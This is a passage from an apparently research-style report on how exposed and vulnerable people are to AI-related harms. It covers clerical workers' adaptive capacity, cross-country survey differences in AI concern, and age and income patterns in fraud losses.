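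To combine the components, Manning and Aguirre first cap extreme values to limit the influence of outliers. They then convert each component to a Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the average, reverse the sign for age, and take a simple average. They rank the occupations by that average. Suppose an occupation's Z-scores are −0.8 for wealth, −0.2 for skills, −0.3 for density and +1.1 for its share of older workers. Its average is (−0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 − 1.1) / 4 = −0.6. If occupations with lower averages employ 14% of workers, its score is 14 out of 100.

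Manning and Aguirre chose equal weights for simplicity. In *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, a commentary on an earlier draft, Papanikolaou (2025) argues that the weights should reflect how much each factor helps people withstand a layoff. Papanikolaou also notes that a home is many households' main form of saving, so the wealth measure may make older homeowners look poorer than they are. The age component is also open to doubt, because losses from labour-saving technology did not vary systematically with age in the US earnings records from 1980 to 2010 that Papanikolaou and others studied.

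### Ten occupations with 6.1 million workers

Workers in more exposed occupations generally have more capacity to adapt. The correlation between the beta exposure score and the capacity index is 0.50, mainly because people in exposed jobs have more savings and work in denser job markets. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. But 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce covered, are in occupations in the lowest quarter for capacity.

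The published scores show that these 6.1 million people work in ten occupations. General office clerks and secretaries make up more than two-thirds of them, and medical secretaries add another 831,000. About 600,000 work outside clerical and administrative jobs, mostly as insurance agents. Workers in some other occupations are just as exposed but have far more capacity to adapt.

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
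|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |

Web designers are more exposed to AI than secretaries, but the index suggests that secretaries would have much more trouble finding comparable work if they lost their jobs.

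Women hold about 86% of the jobs in the vulnerable group, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution report on the same research. The imbalance extends across high-income countries, where the jobs at highest risk of automation account for 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's, according to a study by the International Labour Organization and a Polish research institute cited in Fortune (2026).

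The history of office technology gives clerical workers some reason for pessimism. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *See which jobs are most threatened by AI* (2026), the historian Allison Elias says that secretaries often hoped new machines would free them for higher-level work, but employers tended to expect more work from them for the same or lower pay. The article also describes research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on telephone operating, once one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators who lost their jobs when exchanges became automatic were far more likely than their peers to stop working for good or to take lower-paid jobs. Within years, secretarial and restaurant work offered new jobs to young women, but this did little for the operators who had already lost theirs.

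### Why another count gives 3.3 million

Manning and Aguirre put the vulnerable group at only 3.3 million in the abstract of a second version, a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. They do not explain the difference in either abstract, but the other figures help narrow down the reason.

| | Working paper | Book chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations covered | 356 | 300 |
| Share of US workforce covered | 95.9% | 91.9% |
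| Workers in the most exposed quarter | 37.1 million | 34.7 million |
| Of these, above-median capacity | 26.5 million | 23.9 million |
| Below-median capacity | 10.6 million | 10.8 million |
| Low capacity | 6.1 million | 3.3 million |

The chapter covers fewer occupations, but the number of highly exposed workers with below-median capacity is almost the same in both versions. Nearly three million people therefore seem to have moved from "low" to "below median" instead of dropping out of the data. The most likely group is general office clerks, who number 2.5 million and score 22 in the working paper, just below the cut-off of 25. Each score is a rank among all the occupations covered, so leaving out 56 of them changes the scores of the rest, and a few points would be enough to move office clerks above the cut-off. A change in how Manning and Aguirre calculated a component, or in what they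 counted as low, could have had the same effect.

Even within the working paper, the total depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 20 shrinks the vulnerable group to 2.3 million, and a cut-off of 35 expands it to 7.4 million. The finding that the group is mainly clerical workers is firmer, since it holds in both versions and in most of the alternative formulas Manning and Aguirre tried.

### Where the vulnerable jobs are

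Manning and Aguirre also estimated the share of workers in vulnerable occupations in 927 US metropolitan and smaller urban areas. The average is 3.9%. Shares are highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma; state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Carson City, Nevada; and small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. Universities and state governments employ many clerical staff in these places. Shares are lower in technology centres such as San Jose (2.9%) and Seattle (3.1%).

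The share of workers who are vulnerable varies modestly between areas. It ranges from 2.4% to 6.9%, and in nine areas out of ten it is between 3.1% and 5.2%. In a town with 20,000 workers, the highest share would mean 1,380 vulnerable workers, compared with 780 at the national average. Large cities have the largest number of vulnerable workers because they have the most workers.

The map shows where the vulnerable occupations are, but not how hard it would be to find another job there. Manning and Aguirre calculate one national job density for each occupation, so a secretary in Laramie has the same capacity score as one in Chicago. The map therefore probably understates the disadvantage of small towns.

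### What an occupation's score leaves out

The index averages over people whose circumstances differ widely. Manning and colleagues give the example of computer network architects, who score 99. A 30-year-old in San Francisco who has worked in several industries is probably far better placed to adapt than a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small firm in a smaller market. Office clerks' circumstances also vary, and some clerks have substantial savings or live near many other employers. A low score is therefore some guide to the typical worker's position in an occupation, but a poor guide to any individual's.

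The scores also come from studies of localised layoffs, when other employers nearby were still hiring. If AI reduced demand for secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks at the same time, many people with similar skills would compete for the same openings. Manning and Aguirre give the example of displaced clerical workers moving into child care, which has little exposure to AI but could become harder to enter if many of them tried.

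Manning and Aguirre stress that neither exposure nor the index predicts who will lose a job. Papanikolaou explains that when a technology can do nearly all of an occupation's tasks, as automatic exchanges did for telephone operators, demand for workers collapses. If it can do only a few, workers can spend more time on the others, and demand may hold steady or rise. Secretaries' exposure score of 59% does not show which case applies to them, because it does not measure how the exposure is spread across their tasks. Even if demand for an occupation grows, the people already in it may lose their jobs to newcomers with the right skills.

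How much say workers have over the technology may also matter. Lund and colleagues argue that scores leaving out what workers want will overestimate displacement in fields where workers keep control over how they work. Elias expects clerical workers to have little such control and few good jobs to move to.

### Whether clerical workers worry too little

Clerical workers may worry less about losing their jobs to AI because they use it relatively little, but the expected effect is small. Hartley and colleagues found that office and administrative staff use AI at work less than their exposure scores predict, and that fear of losing a job to AI rises with use. On average, workers who used AI on the job put their chance of losing their job seven percentage points higher than those who did not. If clerical staff were 20 percentage points less likely to use AI than their exposure implies, their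 average estimate would be 1.4 points lower (0.2 × 7).

Clerical workers may also be catching up. *The 2026 State of the Administrative Profession* (2026), from the American Society of Administrative Professionals, reports that 76.9% of administrative professionals use AI in their daily work, up from 26.0% in 2024, but only 47.2% feel confident about integrating it into their workflows. The sample is not representative, since 73.5% hold a college degree and even the most junior respondents earn $67,284 on average.

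The largest survey with answers by occupation comes from SHRM, the US association for human resources professionals. In 2025 it asked 20,262 workers how likely it was, from 0 to 100%, that their employer would eliminate their job within five years because generative AI had made it obsolete. SHRM analysed only the 46 occupations with at least 100 respondents. In those, 39% of workers put the chance at zero, and most put it at 10% or less.

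SHRM also ranked the occupations by their median answer and named the top fifteen. Seven are computing and mathematical jobs, and only two are in office and administrative support (customer service representatives and human resources assistants). Secretaries and general office clerks are not on the list, which fits the idea that they worry less than programmers do. But SHRM does not name the other occupations it analysed, so secretaries may have given low answers or may have been too few to include. SHRM also reports that its own measure of displacement risk correlates strongly with workers' beliefs, but this is weak evidence that the beliefs are accurate, because the measure draws mainly on the same survey.

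Differences by pay give indirect evidence of how clerical workers see the risk. Groundwork Collaborative, which Semafor describes as a liberal group, commissioned a survey of the US workforce in June 2026. According to Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), 6% of the 1,309 employed respondents said that AI would replace their job, while 34% said it would not affect it. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 10% of those earning less than $50,000 expected AI to replace them, compared with 5% of high earners. So did 12% of Black workers, compared with 4% of white workers. Only about 80 respondents in all gave that answer, so these differences are based on few people. The lower-paid group also includes cooks, cashiers and care workers, so the figures are weak evidence about clerks.

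Polls of the general public are no more decisive. In Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53% of respondents feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and the share was similar for men and women. The vulnerable group is too small to show up in such a poll, so the similar shares don't show that women fail to see their greater risk. If women are about half the workforce, the vulnerable jobs employ roughly 7% of working women and 1% of working men. Even if every worker judged their vulnerability correctly, the difference between the sexes would be only a few points.

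Administrative staff have reasons, sound or not, to feel secure. Fortune (2026) described the mood at a May session on AI for administrative professionals as enthusiastic, and some participants said AI could not replace their emotional intelligence and skill in building relationships. ASAP's *The AI Conversation Is Missing Something About Administrative Professionals* likewise argues that the role now extends far beyond traditional clerical support. But of the respondents to ASAP's own survey who were sorted by career stage, two-thirds were at the first stage, which centres on scheduling, organising documents and other basic tasks. People who attend training sessions or answer their professional association's surveys may also be more optimistic than other clerical staff.

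A complete breakdown by occupation of how likely workers think they are to lose their jobs would not settle whether clerical workers are complacent, because adaptive capacity affects how much a layoff would hurt, not how likely it is. A secretary and a marketing manager who face the same risk of redundancy should give the same probability, although the secretary has much more to fear. Complacency would show up in how they rate their chances of recovering from a layoff. Ipsos asked its employed respondents how much they worried about finding a new job, whether they could find one at least as good, and what kind of job they had now, but is holding those answers for a later release.

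## Countries: concern against exposure and preparedness

Rich countries have more jobs that AI can affect, but people in poorer countries tend to have less protection if it takes their work. Many polls suggest that people in rich countries are worried about AI and people in poorer ones are hopeful, but this is only partly right, because the results change with the question asked and with whether the poll includes people who are offline.

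### Where people say they are worried

In spring 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries its question about concern and excitement over AI in daily life. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives the answers for each country. The table shows ten of the countries, in percentages of all adults, and the last column is the remainder.

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
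|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 1 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 2 |
| Kenya | 31 | 43 | 17 | 9 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 16 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |

Israel and South Korea, both high-income, were the only countries Pew surveyed where more people felt mainly excited than mainly concerned about AI. A country's income is a poor predictor of how concerned its people are. The median share of mainly concerned adults is 36% across the 16 high-income countries and 31% across the nine middle-income ones, but the share ranges from 16% to 50% among the high-income countries alone. Pew surveyed no low-income countries.

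Some gaps in concern about AI within countries are wider than most gaps between them. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report in *Concern and excitement about AI* that 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. In the United Kingdom, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned. In many countries, people who spent less time online were more likely to be mainly concerned, and in about half of them, so were people with less education.

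Other surveys show a clearer split by income. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, from a 2025 study with the accounting firm KPMG, puts trust in AI at 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. Half of respondents in emerging economies thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

In June 2026 Public First, a British research firm, asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, respondents in the United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by those in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by respondents in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

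Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) also found that people in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to think that AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, uses earlier Ipsos data to rank Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic. Among other findings, it reports that more than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. This finding is weak evidence of optimism, since people who expect a profound change may dread it.

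Concern also varies among rich Western countries. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that 40–49% of young people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States worried about AI's effect on their future careers, compared with 23–38% in a group of European countries that included Spain. These economies have broadly similar mixes of jobs, so differences in exposure probably explain little of the gap. Fewer young people, 18–31% across all the countries, worried about the jobs they already had.

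### Why the surveys disagree

In September 2026, Pew and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries, five days apart, with headlines that seem to contradict each other. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported pessimism about jobs and inequality. People in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect fewer jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern, though worry was high in Western countries. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

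Both surveys can be right, since a shopkeeper in Jakarta may expect AI to eliminate jobs in Indonesia and still feel good about a tool that writes product descriptions. In both surveys, worry is more common in richer or Western countries, but one suggests that the world as a whole is worried and the other suggests that it isn't.

Brazil's ranking changes even more with the question. In Pew's 2025 survey its adults were the fourth most concerned of 25 countries, and in Public First's poll a year later they were the fourth most positive of 15. The two polls differ in date and sample, but wording may account for much of the contrast. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement about AI in daily life, while Public First asks them to judge AI's effect on society. A Brazilian parent who worries about deepfakes but expects AI to improve hospitals could sincerely tell Pew they are more concerned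 than excited and tell Public First that AI is good for society.

The results of the largest and oldest of these surveys reverse the usual pattern. For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), Gallup asked 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39% expected it mostly to help, 28% mostly to harm, and 30% had no opinion or did not know. More people expected harm than help in Southern Asia and every African region, while more expected help in every European region and in Eastern Asia, where the split was 57% to 13%.

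These interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, so they are a poor guide to how people feel now. Most of the change since may have happened in rich countries. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, more adults were mainly concerned than mainly excited in India, Kenya and Nigeria, which fits the 2021 result for their regions. In Australia, by contrast, 49% were mainly concerned and 13% mainly excited, although the wider region had expected more help than harm in 2021. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but Pew also recorded a jump in American concern in the months after ChatGPT's release.

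Sampling matters as much as wording. Ipsos' respondents in emerging economies are more urban, better educated and more connected than the general population, whereas the World Risk Poll included people who were offline. In 2021 only 31% of people in Southern Asia and 27% in Central and Western Africa had used the internet in the previous 30 days.

Polling only people who are online can make a country look more optimistic about AI than it is. Suppose that 30% of a country's adults are online, and that 60% of those expect AI to help and 20% expect it to harm. Among the offline majority, 15% expect help and 40% expect harm. A poll of online adults would find three optimists for every pessimist, but a poll of all adults would find 28.5% optimists (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 15) and 34% pessimists (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 40). The assumption that offline people are more pessimistic is consistent with Pew's finding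 about people who spend less time online.

Two samples from India show how much survey results can depend on who is asked. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 58% of employees worldwide, and over 80% in India, use AI at work at least semi-regularly. Yet in Pew's survey, which sampled the whole adult population, only 46% of Indians had heard or read even a little about AI. The Indian employees in the first sample must be a small, connected part of the country.

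Pew's own figures for poorer countries have a different problem, because many respondents may not have heard of AI. In India, 74% of adults answered the question about concern and excitement, but only 46% said they had heard anything about AI. So at least 28% of adults, more than a third of those who answered, did so without saying they had heard of AI. In Kenya, the figure is at least 43% of adults, nearly half of those who answered. The answers from these people probably reflect feelings about new technology in general more than about AI.

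Learning about AI does not seem to make people worried in itself, so hopeful countries will not necessarily become as worried as the United States once their people learn more. Across Pew's 25 countries, people in richer countries were more likely to have heard a lot about AI, with a correlation of 0.81 between that share and income per head. But within many countries, people who had heard a lot were more likely to be mainly excited. Among South Koreans, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Still, the hopeful mood in India may not last, as Stanford HAI reports that nervousness about AI products rose more sharply there between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed.

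Pew's interview method also varied with countries' income. Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries, but Israel was the only rich country where it did so. In the others it used the telephone or online panels. People may be less willing to sound pessimistic, or to admit that they know nothing about AI, in person. The five-point gap between richer and poorer countries is small enough that this effect could have created it or hidden a larger one.

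### Jobs: exposed countries and replaceable workers

Economists can score a country's exposure by averaging the scores of its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each. Advanced economies tend to score higher, mainly because more of their people work in offices, where language models can do more of the tasks. On this measure, people in rich countries have more reason to worry about their jobs, and the broad ranking of countries by concern in the Ipsos and Public First surveys is about right.

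The average doesn't show whether AI will make workers more productive at the tasks it can do or replace them. According to Anthropic, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has noted that advanced economies are more broadly exposed, but that workers in lower-income countries may have less access to the skills and infrastructure that let AI assist them instead of replacing them. A lawyer with reliable internet, a digital archive and clients who pay for advice can hand research to an AI system and spend the time on the advice, but a typist paid by the page has no such higher-value work to move to.

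In the following invented example only office work is exposed.

| | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in offices | 45% | 15% |
| Share of an office worker's tasks that AI can affect | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks that AI does without the worker | 30% | 60% |
| National exposure (row 1 × row 2) | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| Share of each office worker's tasks replaced (row 2 × row 3) | 15% | 30% |
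| Share of all workers' tasks replaced (row 1 × row 2 × row 3) | 6.75% | 4.5% |

The richer country is three times as exposed and loses more work overall, but office workers in the poorer country lose twice as large a share of their tasks as those in the richer one. A national ranking would correctly put the poorer country in less danger overall, but it would not show that its office workers are in more danger.

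Anthropic's Economic Index Survey offers some evidence for this pattern. Respondents in high-income countries thought AI could do a smaller share of their tasks by itself than respondents elsewhere did, by about ten percentage points on average. Anthropic's researchers suggest that AI may substitute for more of workers' daily tasks in lower-income countries. Their earlier work found that people in those countries hand whole tasks to Claude more often, even after allowing for differences in the types of task.

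There are other explanations. Claude users in a poorer country are probably a narrower group than those in a rich one, perhaps with more freelancers who do well-defined online jobs. They may also be younger. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience gave a share roughly ten points lower than people in their first year of work. The gap between countries is no larger than that, so differences in experience could explain part of it. The shares are also respondents' opinions, not measurements of what AI can do. Users in rich and poor countries expected the share to rise by about the same amount over the next year.

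Respondents in lower-income countries were also more worried about job loss, both for themselves and for their colleagues. Most polls of the general public find the opposite, and the choice of respondents is a likely reason. Claude users everywhere tend to do work that AI can affect, so comparing them removes much of the difference in exposure between countries, but not the difference in how secure people are. However, the survey asked about losing a job for any reason, so the answers may reflect less stable labour markets more than AI.

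The harm from losing a job depends on public protection as well as savings, and that protection is likely to be weaker in many countries where AI is newest. Lloyd's Register Foundation notes that countries where digital technologies are relatively new are less likely to have adopted policies against their risks, and that many people there may lack the skills to avoid them. In the Melbourne study, 70% of respondents thought AI needed regulation, while 43% thought existing laws were adequate.

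### Stolen data and unfair decisions

Looking only at jobs would make poorer countries seem safer than they are. People without office jobs can also lose money or be treated unfairly because of a digital system. Pollsters have measured one such harm, the theft of personal information, across many countries. This theft doesn't always involve AI, but stolen details can help a fraudster use AI to write a convincing message or impersonate somebody.

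The World Risk Poll asked internet users how worried they were that somebody would steal their personal information online. Worldwide, 77% were very or somewhat worried. A majority were very worried in only five regions: Central and Western Africa (62%), Southeastern Asia (61%), Southern Africa (60%), Latin America and the Caribbean (56%), and Eastern Africa (54%).

On average, worry was higher in countries that scored lower on the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index. Victims have less chance of getting their money back where courts and police are weak, so these users seem to worry most where a theft would be hardest to put right. Less financially secure users were also among the most worried. Unlike the surveys of AI and jobs, this comparison shows no ranking error. But a low score indicates poor protection, not how many thefts occur, so it can't show whether the level of worry is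 right.

People may also recognise the risk of unfair decisions from experience. An AI system that sorts job applications or loan requests can repeat the bias in its training data. In the World Risk Poll, 35% of people who had faced discrimination because of their race or nationality, skin colour or sex expected AI mostly to help, and 35% expected it mostly to harm. In 16 countries, including three in Scandinavia, the share expecting harm was at least ten points higher among people who had faced discrimination over skin colour, race or nationality, or religion than among others. The question was about AI in general, so respondents may have had other harms in mind, but the gap is consistent with people judging how such systems might treat them.

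### The United States and India

In Pew's figures for 2025, the United States and India seem to show the sharpest contrast between a worried rich country and a hopeful poorer one.

| Share of adults | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned about AI in daily life | 50% | 19% |
| Mainly excited | 10% | 16% |
| Gave no answer on concern or excitement | 2% | 26% |
| Had heard a lot about AI | 47% | 14% |
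| Had heard nothing about AI | 5% | 35% |
| Trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively | 44% | 89% |

Much of the contrast between Americans and Indians comes from people who did not answer. Among those who did, 51% of Americans and 26% of Indians were mainly concerned, which makes Americans about twice as likely to be mainly concerned, rather than 2.6 times as likely when people who did not answer are included. The gap shrinks further, to 90% against 78%, if people who were equally concerned and excited also count as concerned. Even in India, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited. India looks far more hopeful in Public First's poll, where only Nigerians and Vietnamese were more positive about AI's effect on society.

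Figures on trust also need careful reading, because they don't measure how well a government would protect somebody who lost a job or savings. In India, 89% of adults trusted their government to regulate AI, but only 46% said they had heard of AI. At least 43% therefore trusted the government to regulate AI without having said they had heard of it, and they were probably expressing confidence in the government itself. Pew found a similar effect of politics in the United States, where 54% of Republicans trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats (both figures include independents who lean towards the party).

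There is only weak evidence that Indians are complacent about AI. Pew asked respondents to choose between concern and excitement, not to estimate risk, and most of those who answered were at least as concerned as excited. Because most Indians do not do the office work that is exposed to language models, AI threatens a smaller share of jobs in India than in the United States, and a farm labourer in Bihar is probably right not to worry about losing work to a chatbot.

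People who see the risks of AI can also be hopeful about it because they expect large gains. Suppose a freelance designer in Pune and an accountant in Ohio each see a 20% chance of losing three months' income to AI, an expected loss of 5% of a year's income. Each also sees a 60% chance that AI will raise their income, by 25% for the designer, who can now reach foreign clients, and by 5% for the accountant. Overall, the designer expects to gain 10% of a year's income (15 − 5) and the accountant expects to lose 2% (3 − 5). Asked whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks, they will give opposite answers, although they perceive the same risk.

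GZERO Media reports that optimism about AI in developing countries is often linked to hopes of economic growth and wider access to opportunities. If those hopes prove wrong, people will have overestimated the benefits rather than underestimated the harm, and better information about risk would not correct that mistake.

The word "complacency" might better fit the smaller group of Indians who do routine work online or in offices and could lose it to AI without much support from an employer or the state. National samples include too few of them to show what they think. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's finding that Claude users in lower-income countries were more worried about losing their jobs than users in rich ones. This suggests they were not complacent, but they had noticed AI early and chosen to pay attention to it. Office workers who have not followed AI may know much less about what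 it can do in their jobs.

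## Fraud and deepfakes by age: who worries, who is deceived, who loses most

Fraud is easier to measure than job loss because victims usually know that they have lost money, and roughly how much. Linking it to AI is harder. Fraudsters now use AI to write messages, clone voices and fake videos, but they ran similar schemes without it, and few victims can tell whether AI was used. Most of the evidence therefore covers fraud of every kind. Older Americans worry about fraud more than younger ones do, but whether they are more at risk depends on how risk is measured. In most surveys, younger adults lose money at least as often, but older adults lose larger amounts, and poorer households suffer most from their losses.

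### Older people worry more about scams

Gallup ran its survey in January and February 2026 with the Stop Scams Alliance, whose funders include banks, telecommunications companies and Meta. The share of adults who called scams a major threat rose with age, from 51% of younger adults to 68% of 40- to 59-year-olds and 80% of older adults. Age groups differed less when Gallup asked how badly a scam hurts its victim financially, with 70% of the youngest group and 85% of the oldest calling the consequences very harmful.

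In a Pew survey of 9,397 US adults, about 65% of those under 30 called online scams a major problem for the country, compared with nearly 90% of those aged 50 and over (Gottfried, Park and Anderson, 2025, *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*).

These questions are about people in general, and the age gap shrinks when people rate their own worry. *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* describes a survey of 1,696 adults by AARP, the US membership organisation for people aged 50 and over. On a scale from 0 to 10, 63% of the over-50s rated their worry at 6 or more, compared with 55% of younger adults. That gap is 8 points, compared with 29 on Gallup's threat question. The scales and age bands differ, but older and younger people may differ more in how dangerous they think the country is than in how afraid they are for themselves.

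Americans of all ages also see older people as the likely victims. In the Pew survey, 84% thought adults aged 65 and over were extremely or very likely to fall for an online scam, and only 22% thought so of adults aged 30 and under. Young and old respondents gave almost the same answer about older people but differed about the young. Among respondents aged 65 and over, 27% thought the younger group was highly likely to fall victim, compared with 15% of respondents under 30.

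This can be true even though 87% of respondents in the AARP survey agreed that fraud can happen to anyone and only 9% thought it mainly happens to older adults. Someone may believe that anyone can lose money to fraud and still think older people are more likely to than younger people. A woman in her 50s who lost money to a fake job offer told Gallup that she had always thought "it was the older people that got scammed".

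### Who loses money most often

Gallup found that scammers had deceived similar shares of each age group in 2025. Rates were higher, by a statistically significant margin, among people with lower incomes, people of colour and those without a bachelor's degree, but Gallup concluded that such traits are generally poor predictors of who becomes a victim. One man in his 20s who lost money to a fake seller on social media was studying cybersecurity at the time.

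Other surveys find clear age patterns but disagree on their direction. Some find that younger people lose money more often, including CFP Board's *Don't Fall for It* (2026), a survey of 1,218 people by the US body that certifies financial planners.

| Survey | What it counted | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Losing money to a scammer in 2025 | Similar | Similar |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Ever losing money to an online scam or attack | 26% (18–29) | 15% (65 and over) |
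| CFP Board | Losing money to fraud in the past three years | 32% (45 and under) | 20% (over 45) |
| AARP | Ever having money stolen, or personal information stolen and misused | 35% (18–49) | 41% (50 and over) |

The CFP Board's percentages may cover only people whom fraudsters had targeted, since its report does not make the base clear.

The period a survey covers matters because people accumulate losses over a lifetime. Gallup found that 6% of adults had lost money to a scammer in 2025, but 24% had at some point in their adult lives. If each age group faced the same risk every year, the share who had ever lost money would rise with age, but in the Pew survey it falls. Online fraud may not have been common for long enough for a 70-year-old's extra decades to add much, or older people may have forgotten small losses. Younger people may also lose money online more often, as the CFP Board's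 three-year figures suggest.

AARP's opposite result is probably due largely to its broader definition, which counts people as victims if someone stole and used their card number, even if they never spoke to a fraudster. Gallup excluded such cases unless the thief had tricked the victim. Gottfried and colleagues found that 53% of people aged 50 to 64 had experienced fraudulent card charges, compared with 40% of those under 30. According to AARP's headline, older Americans have "lost money", but some of those it counts may have had only their information misused.

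Younger and older adults also tend to fall for different scams. In the Pew survey, 42% of adults under 30 had bought something online that was counterfeit or never arrived and could not get a refund, compared with 26% of those aged 65 and over. Fletcher (2025), in *FTC Data Insights*, reports that adults under 60 are much more likely than older adults to report losses to online shopping, investment and job scams. Many of these scams begin when the victim is looking for something, as with a woman in her 40s who told Gallup that she had searched for airline tickets and found a fraudulent seller.

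### Who loses the most money

Older people lose the most money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public, and its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* gives complaints and losses by age. The last column divides losses by complaints.

| Age of complainant | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
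| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

The number of complaints from people aged 60 and over looks large partly because that group spans several decades, while most other groups span one. The width of an age group does not inflate the average loss, which rises with each older group.

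Younger adults fall for investment fraud more often, but older victims lose more money because they have more savings. Among adults under 30 in the Pew survey, 15% said they had given money to a fake online investment, five times the share among those aged 65 and over. In the FBI's data, people aged 60 and over lost an average of about $208,000 per investment complaint, compared with about $27,000 for people in their 20s.

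Averages overstate what a typical victim loses because a few people lose very large sums. Among people who reported losing money to fraud in 2024, the median loss was about $417 for those in their 20s and $1,000 for those in their 70s, according to AARP's summary of FTC data. The older group's median was more than twice the younger group's, but far below the FBI's averages.

Whether older people underestimate the danger also depends on whether their guesses are compared with the average or the median loss. AARP asked adults aged 50 and over how much an older person typically loses to fraud. Nearly half said $10,000 or more, and only 16% said more than $50,000. AARP concludes that they underestimate the losses, because the FBI's average for people aged 60 and over in 2024 was $83,000. That average can't include every complaint. The FBI reports that older people's losses rose by 59% in 2025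 and their complaints by 37%, which implies an average of about $33,000 per complaint in 2024. The higher figure may leave out complaints with no financial loss. More importantly, the question was about a typical loss, for which the median is the better guide, and a guess of $10,000 was about ten times the median.

Financial loss is also a poor measure of the harm some crimes do to younger people. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. The FBI's figures include 22,061 sextortion submissions from people in their 20s, with an average loss of $330, and 6,121 from people aged 60 and over, with an average loss of about $2,400. More than half of the submissions that gave an age came from people under 30. Ranking age groups by dollars lost would show older people at greater risk, though a frightened 19-year-old who pays nothing may suffer more than a pensioner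 who pays $2,400.

### Who suffers the most hardship

The hardship a loss causes depends on how much money the household has left. A family with $400 in the bank that loses $500 may miss the rent, while a family with $400,000 that loses $20,000 may only postpone a new car, even though the FBI would record the second loss as 40 times larger.

In a Gallup survey, 46% of scammed households reported severe or moderate hardship, compared with 58% of those earning less than $80,000. In two-thirds of scams, the victim recovered nothing. Even among victims who recovered all the money, almost four in ten reported severe or moderate hardship. One woman in her 50s waited only three days for a refund, but she was living pay cheque to pay cheque and said three days could mean a tank of petrol to get to work.

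Poorer people also lose money more often. In the Pew survey, 26% of adults in lower-income households had lost money to an online scam or attack, compared with 15% in upper-income households, a gap as wide as the one between the youngest and oldest adults. The gap by race was similar, with 29% of Black adults having lost money compared with 18% of white adults.

Yet people with higher incomes are more likely to expect fraud. The CFP Board found that 51% of those with household incomes of at least $75,000 thought a fraudster would probably target them or their household within a year, compared with 41% of those with less. They were probably right to expect more attempts. In the Pew survey, 72% of upper-income adults received scam emails at least weekly, compared with 58% of lower-income adults, and the gap was about as large for text messages. But poorer people lose money more often, so people's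 expectations of being targeted are a poor guide to who is likely to be hurt.

Gallup found little or no difference by household income in how harmful people thought the financial consequences of a scam were. The question was about an individual in the United States, not the respondent, so richer and poorer respondents may have pictured the same kind of victim.

Gallup breaks down hardship by income but not by age. Only 472 respondents lived in a household that a scammer had deceived, too few to split by both age and income. It is therefore unclear whether a 70-year-old on a small pension fares worse than a 25-year-old on low wages, though the 25-year-old has more working years to replace the money.

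### What complaint records miss

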